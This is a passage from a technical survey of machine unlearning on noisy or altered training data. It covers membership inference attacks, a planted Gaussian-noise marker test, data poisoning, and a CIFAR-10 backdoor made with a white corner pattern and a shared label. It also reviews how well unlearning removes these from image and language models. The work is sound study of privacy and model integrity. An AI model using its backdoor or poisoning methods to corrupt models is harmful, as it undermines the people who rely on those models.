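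In neural networks, a wrong label, such as "chair" on a picture of a cat, makes a record stand out much as large noise does. When Chen and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the LiRA attack rose from 74.2% to 78.9%, and that of the attack based on modified uncertainty rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy rose further as they changed more labels, up to half of them.

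These averages cover all the training images, and nine in ten of those kept their correct labels, so they don't show how exposed the mislabelled images were. The change was also small for the attacks' most confident guesses. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members found by the modified-uncertainty attack rose from 8.9% to 9.2%, while the share found by another attack, RMIA, fell from 9.4% to 7.2%. The evidence that wrong labels raise the average risk is good, but the evidence that they expose more people with near certainty is weaker.

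Natural noise is less predictable. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examines CIFAR-10 images that an attack identified at a 1% false positive rate, including a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a frog with an unusually big face. It calls several of these images noisy or unclear, but also suggests that noisy and unclear images may resist attack and that clear images with unusual features are the most vulnerable. These statements are hard to reconcile. Noise may expose an image when it gives the model something distinctive to memorise and protect it when it hides identifying details, but a few example images are not enough to establish this.

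### Which randomness does ε measure?

An unlearning experiment on noisy data has at least three sources of randomness: the noise in the records, the random choices in training, and any noise that the unlearning method adds. Only randomness hidden from the attacker counts toward an unlearning certificate. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* hides only which records were used in training and the random numbers drawn during training and unlearning.

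Adding noise to the records may lower the measured ε even when the unlearning method is the same. This can happen if the researchers draw new noise for every run and give the auditor only the clean originals, because the noise then becomes part of the hidden randomness. If they instead add noise once and give the auditor the noisy copies, the noise is part of the data and does not lower ε.

In the average model, with noise on ten records and no unlearning, testing the noisy copies gives a lower bound on ε of ln(80/1), or 4.4, while testing the clean originals gives ln(9.2/1), or 2.2. With noise on every record and still no unlearning, testing the clean originals gives 0.8. A paper that reported only the last figure would make a method that does nothing look fairly good.

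### How to make a noisy experiment interpretable

The controls need the same noise as the forget set, and the simplest way to ensure this is to add the noise before deciding which records to train on. Naderloui and colleagues already split their target records into three equal groups. The model never trains on the first group, trains on the second and unlearns it, and trains on the third and keeps it. They rotate the groups across reference models so that every record takes every role. If all the target records got their noise before the split, the controls would match the forget set. The same would be true of the random halves in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. Researchers could then use a classifier like the one in *FiMMIA* to check that nothing other than training separates the groups.

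Researchers also need to state which versions of each record the method should remove, which version the attack tests, and what the retrained model trains on. If the retained records carry noise, the retrained model has to use the same noisy records. In the average model, a retrained mean built from clean records would have an error about 3.2 times smaller than one built from noisy records, so anyone could tell the two apart whatever happened to the forget set.

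Even with matching noise, the retrained model is an imperfect reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* points out that this model depends on one particular way of training and that the retained data may contain information related to the forget set.

A do-nothing baseline shows how much there was to remove. Hayes and colleagues included one when they tested U-LiRA, by running the attack on models that had not gone through unlearning. Chen and colleagues propose a related check, the fixed-data audit, which applies an attack to the same forget set in the original model and in the retrained one. A reliable attack should label the records as members for the original model and as non-members for the retrained one.

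That check involves no unlearning method, so it measures only the attack. If the attack produces nearly the same result for both models, as it would with calibrated noise on every record, the experiment can't show that one unlearning method is better than another. Chen and colleagues found that an attack comparing records with a reference group of known non-members generally did best, but LiRA did slightly better when the forget set was a whole class.

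Ten removed records are also too few to distinguish a detection rate of 9% from one of 1%, because the attack would find about one record in the first case and usually none in the second. Repeating the training 100 times with ten new records each time would raise the expected counts to about 90 and 10.

Each guarantee needs its own ε. One value should describe any calibrated noise in the records and be reported with the unit it protects. A second should describe the training, and a third how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one. Gu and colleagues set separate limits when they tested unlearning on models trained with DP-SGD. They held retained records to the training ε and removed records to a much stricter limit, for which they suggest 0.01.

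The stricter limit is hard to test. At a 1% false positive rate, it lets an attack find at most 1.01% of the removed records, and detecting a difference of 0.01 percentage points would take millions of trials. The removed records in the private models became safer after unlearning, but that doesn't show they met the stricter limit.

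## What have experiments with noisy removed data found?

When researchers add noise to training records and then try to unlearn those records quickly, a detectable trace usually remains in the model, even if the model passes a simple membership test. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that planted known random noise in a few training images and then looked for that noise in the model. Other experiments altered the labels, or altered only the copy of the forget set that the unlearning method received. None of these experiments used noise calibrated for differential privacy, so none directly tests the deletion of records that differential privacy protects.

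### Planting noise and looking for it afterwards

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used noise as a marker. On CIFAR-10 the procedure had four steps:

1. Choose 750 of the 50,000 training images at random (1.5%), add Gaussian noise of variance 0.32 to every colour value, and keep the noise on file. The labels stay the same.
2. Train a model on the 750 noisy images and the 49,250 clean ones.
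3. Have an unlearning method remove the 750 noisy images.
4. For each of the 750, take the clean original and compute the input gradient, a list of 3,072 numbers that describes how the model's loss changes as each colour value rises. Then measure how well this list lines up with the stored noise.

The score for one image is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s · ‖g‖),

where g is the input gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, ξ is the stored noise and s is the noise's standard deviation. The term ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

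If the model never trained on the noise, g does not depend on ξ. Then ⟨g, ξ⟩ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s · ‖g‖. Dividing by s · ‖g‖ gives a standard normal score. For example, if an image has only two values and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the score is 0.6 times the first noise value plus 0.8 times the second, with the noise measured in units of s. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The variance is 1 for any other gradient too, so the score has the same distribution after perfect removal for every network.

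If the model trained on the noisy image, its loss probably falls as the image changes from the clean original to the noisy copy, and the score tends to be negative. In one run, the 750 scores averaged −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after the model trained a little longer on the retain set with some noise in the updates. Scores for new noise that the model had not trained on averaged 0.013.

The average of 750 independent standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√750, or 0.037, so the score after unlearning is more than six standard deviations from zero. Perfect retraining would produce an average that far out with a probability of about 1.5 in 10 billion. A method that satisfied the unlearning definition with δ = 0 could raise that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, which still leaves it under 3% at ε = 19. One trained model is enough to reject any ε up to 19 for the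 750 images as a group. U-LiRA and similar attacks need hundreds of reference models because nobody knows in advance how a model that never saw a record will respond to it. This test doesn't need them because the distribution of the score after perfect retraining is known from theory.

The evidence about any single image is much weaker. A shift of about a third of a standard deviation lets an attacker find only 2.4% of the noisy images at a 1% false positive rate.

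### Eight methods against the marker

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and gave each of eight unlearning methods up to 10% of that computation. Four methods train further on the retain set and differ in whether they add noise and whether they change the whole network or only its last three layers. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB use the forget set in training. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the other data. The table gives averages over several runs for the methods with exact figures.

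| Method | Noisy images found at 1% FPR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Resetting and retraining the last three layers | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Full retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% |

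Noisy fine-tuning came closest to retraining. The test found 2.0% of the forget set after six epochs and 1.5% after ten, or about 11 of the 750 images, where chance alone would give seven or eight. This small excess seems harmless for any one image, but the group average can still show clearly that the method did not remove everything. SCRUB and SSD also fell short of retraining. When Pawelczyk and colleagues made SSD's changes stronger, the model lost accuracy while the test still recognised much of the forget set.

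They repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, which they trained to classify 25,000 film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. Because Gaussian noise can't be added to words, they added it, with variance 0.1, to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the model. At a 10% false positive rate, the test found 11.9% of the 375 noisy reviews before any unlearning, about seven more reviews than expected by chance, which is too small a difference to rank the methods. With 2.5% of the reviews noisy, the test found 14.3% before unlearning and 11.0% after noisy fine-tuning, but accuracy after noisy fine-tuning was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

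Most of the eight methods passed the simple membership test, which uses a single loss threshold. But that test found almost nothing at low false positive rates even before unlearning, so passing it doesn't show that a method removed the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the marker only with this weak test, and an attack that adjusts for each record might also have found the remaining traces.

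### What the marker can and cannot reveal

The noise gives the 750 images no useful privacy, because its ε is in the thousands. The other 98.5% of the images have no noise. The testers also store the noise, so they could subtract it from any noisy image to recover the original.

A high score proves that training on the noisy records still affects the model, but it does not measure how exposed the clean photograph is. The experiment also does not show that noisy records are harder to remove than clean ones, because the test needs planted noise and has no clean forget set for comparison. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) keeps the forget and retain sets clean and perturbs images only at test time. Unlearned and retrained models can still behave differently on the perturbed images, so removal can fail without any noise in the training data.

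Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested poisons, which are training records that an attacker alters to change the model's behaviour. One kind lowers overall accuracy, and 750 such images cut the model's test accuracy to 81.7%. Ten epochs of plain fine-tuning raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, although the same method had no effect on the Gaussian marker. Resetting the last three layers instead lowered accuracy to 49.9%. Another kind of poison makes the model misclassify one chosen image, and fine-tuning mostly failed to undo it. This attack is an unreliable test because it worked on only about 30% of the chosen images.

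*Position* (2026) describes poisons as a useful test because they affect behaviour indirectly, so a model cannot pass just by not repeating particular outputs. The Gaussian marker has a similar advantage. It hardly affects accuracy, so an unlearning method cannot hide it by adjusting the model's answers on a few records.

### Why the traces might persist

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary records do, so a method limited to a few steps can't move them all the way back. They tested this with logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images required a much larger change in the weights than removing 384 random clean ones.

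The other explanation is that the poison may move the weights in a direction that training on clean records can hardly reverse. In a linear model, a gradient step on a record can move the weights only along that record, so if clean records hardly vary in the poison's direction, training on them will hardly move the weights back. To test this, they built a dataset of 10,000 records with 1,000 numbers each, in which the first 50 numbers had variance 1 and the rest had variance 0.0001. Plain gradient descent on a squared loss corrects errors in the weights on the low-variance numbers about 10,000 times more slowly than errors in the weights on the first 50. After they added 1,000 poisoned records, the updates from clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change that removal required. Removing 3,200 clean records, which moved the weights by a similar distance, did not cause this problem.

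Both tests used simple models and deliberately designed poisons, and neither used Gaussian noise. The explanations plausibly apply to random noise, since it enlarges a record and points in a direction unrelated to the other records, but this is an inference. The second explanation would favour methods that use the forget set. Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use it, but none of them matched retraining either, so missing directions cannot be the full explanation.

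### Noise that was meant to protect the data

Some people make small, computed changes to their images before publishing them so that a model trained on the copies learns little. Often the changes do this by making the model's error on each image low from the start. In *SoK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained entirely on images protected in one of these ways classified 20.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.5% after ordinary training.

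Zhang and colleagues then tested requests to delete such images. In one experiment, 90% of the images in a class were protected and 10% were clean, and the unlearning method had to remove one of the two groups. They tried fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, and a Hessian-type correction. None removed the protected images as well as retraining did without harming the model elsewhere.

Membership attacks on the clean originals, which the model had never trained on in that form, were often more successful after unlearning than on the retrained model, especially with fine-tuning and the Hessian-type correction. Sometimes a model that had lost accuracy on the originals still leaked membership. The attacks use the model's probabilities without adjusting for how hard each image is, so part of the increase may come from the model getting better at the whole class when it trains further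 on the remaining clean images.

An experiment on text had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral, a language model with 7 billion weights, on altered text and then tried to make it forget three tasks. On one of them, the model was 76.1% accurate before unlearning, and a retrained model was 66.1% accurate. All three unlearning methods raised accuracy, to between 79.6% and 80.7%, when they should have lowered it toward 66.1%.

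This experiment comes closest to the case of a hospital that adds noise to protect its patients and later receives deletion requests. But the protective alterations are designed to interfere with training and have no ε value. Calibrated random noise could behave quite differently.

### Wrong labels and records that nobody found

When a label is wrong, the aim is usually to repair the model's answers, which is called corrective unlearning. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) tested it on two kinds of alteration, assuming the model's owner had found only some of the altered records. In the first, they put a small white pattern in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the data, and gave them all the same label. This creates a backdoor, a hidden rule that assigns that label to any image with the pattern. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats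 and half the dogs.

Retraining without the known bad records had no effect on the backdoor until the owner had found at least 80% of them. At 80%, 100 altered images are still in the retain set, and the retrained model relearns the rule they all share. With the swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the owner found more of them.

Retraining still removes the named records exactly, but it does not make the model behave as if nobody had altered any record. How far it falls short depends on whether the remaining bad records reinforce one another. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network can learn a backdoor pattern and apply it to new images, while random wrong labels share no pattern, so the network has to memorise them one by one. Independent Gaussian noise should resemble random labels. The model does not learn one patient's noise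 from another patient's scan, so retraining remains the right reference for deleting noisy records on request.

The same distinction helps explain SSD's mixed results. SSD removed the backdoor after Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the altered images, because a few weights carried most of the link between the pattern and the label. But it also lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points, and it did not reduce the influence of the swapped labels, which was spread over many weights. The 750 unrelated noise patterns in the Gaussian test probably don't share a small group of weights either.

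Mozafari and colleagues repair a model without using any of its training data. They collect new examples, add the kind of error they suspect in the training data, and briefly fine-tune the model on them, which makes its faults worse. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. This recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, but the method does not identify which records were in the training data, so it cannot be used to delete a particular record on request.

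*SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) also avoids looking for bad records. It takes the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss, assumes their labels are right, and adjusts each layer's weights to favour the activity patterns these images produce. On CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the labels wrong, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Fine-tuning on 5,000 images reached 85.2%, SCRUB 83.8% and retraining 92.5%. The seven-point gap between SAP and retraining is evidence that the influence of wrong labels is hard to remove with little computation, even when accuracy is the only aim.

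### When the kind of label error matters

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests five methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four artificial kinds of label error: random errors across all classes, swaps between similar classes, errors that depend on the individual image, and pictures that belong to none of the classes. It also uses Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs, about 20% of which had wrong labels from the start. Each method ran for ten epochs and, for the artificial errors, was given a complete list of the bad records.

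Fine-tuning on the retain set worked well for most kinds of error. With 40% of labels swapped between similar classes, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 92.8%, close to the 93.3% from retraining. Methods that disturb the old labels did better where the errors depended on the image. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes, compared with 15.1 minutes for retraining. On the food photographs it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 73.1%, while retraining reached 74.2%, though these figures come from single runs.

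Removing noisy data instead lowered accuracy when the noise consisted of images from outside the dataset's classes. Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images under arbitrary labels. The model trained on this mix was 95.1% accurate, and the model retrained without the CIFAR-100 images was 93.8% accurate. At 60%, the figures were 95.1% and 91.0%. The CIFAR-100 images had wrong labels but still helped the network learn useful visual features, and removing them left less data. Keeping them therefore gives a more accurate model, but someone who has to delete them still needs to match the less accurate retrained model.

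Santana and Cordeiro measured only accuracy and running time, and deliberately left out membership tests. Their results therefore do not show whether any method would satisfy a request to delete a mislabelled record.

### Random labels as an unlearning method

Random relabelling adds noise to the forget set after the model has trained on the true records. The method replaces each label in the forget set with one drawn at random from all the classes, then trains the model for a few epochs on the retain set and the relabelled records together. On CIFAR-10, about one record in ten keeps its old label by chance.

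A label drawn this way contains no information about the old one, which is randomised response at ε = 0. But this guarantee covers only the new label. The model's weights still reflect the original training, and there is no guarantee of how much of it a few epochs will overwrite. The method also trains again on the images it is meant to remove, so it can increase their influence even as it weakens the link to their labels.

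Random relabelling is therefore a reasonable way to repair wrong labels but a risky way to delete correct ones. If a cat image is mislabelled, the model should lose the answer it learned. But if a scan has the right diagnosis, training on a random label moves the model away from a model retrained without that scan, as happened in the tests by Fan and colleagues. Conversely, Goel and colleagues found that a method that makes the model's outputs on the forget set random did poorly at repair, because the owner wants correct answers there.

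### Degraded copies of the forget set

An organisation may no longer have the exact text it has to remove from a language model. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* tests whether unlearning with an altered copy works on a model trained on the original text. The altered copies either lacked 30% of their tokens or were rewritten by a language model, with or without a hidden watermark.

One experiment tried to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget text. It measured the share of multiple-choice questions the model still answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Another experiment tried to remove the text of the Harry Potter books from a different model, using a method that makes the text less probable than it was under the original model. For this experiment, the table shows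 a membership score, where zero means no leakage.

| Copy used for unlearning | Biosecurity questions answered correctly | Membership score for the books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | −57.5 |
| Clean text | 32.3% | −42.1 |
| 30% masked | 33.8% | −49.4 |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | −53.4 |
| Watermarked (KGW method) | 31.3% | −53.5 |
| Watermarked (SynthID method) | 32.2% | −48.7 |

On the questions, unlearning with each damaged copy worked about as well as unlearning with the clean text, and the resulting models got largely the same questions wrong. This is probably because the damaged copies kept roughly nine in ten of the important technical words, and unlearning with those words alone worked as well as with the full text. Unlearning was less effective when more than 30% of the tokens were masked or when the watermark was strong enough to garble the sentences. The questions measure whether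 a topic is gone, but many documents share a topic, so the results don't show whether the influence of a particular document was removed.

The membership scores are closer to what a deletion request requires, but the results on them are worse. Even the clean text moved the score only about a quarter of the way to zero, and the rewritten copy moved it 7% of the way, though the paper describes the suppression of leakage as strong. With every copy, the model almost completely stopped reciting the books. An organisation that had kept only degraded copies could probably use them to stop a model from repeating a text, but someone testing whether the model had trained on that text would notice little change.
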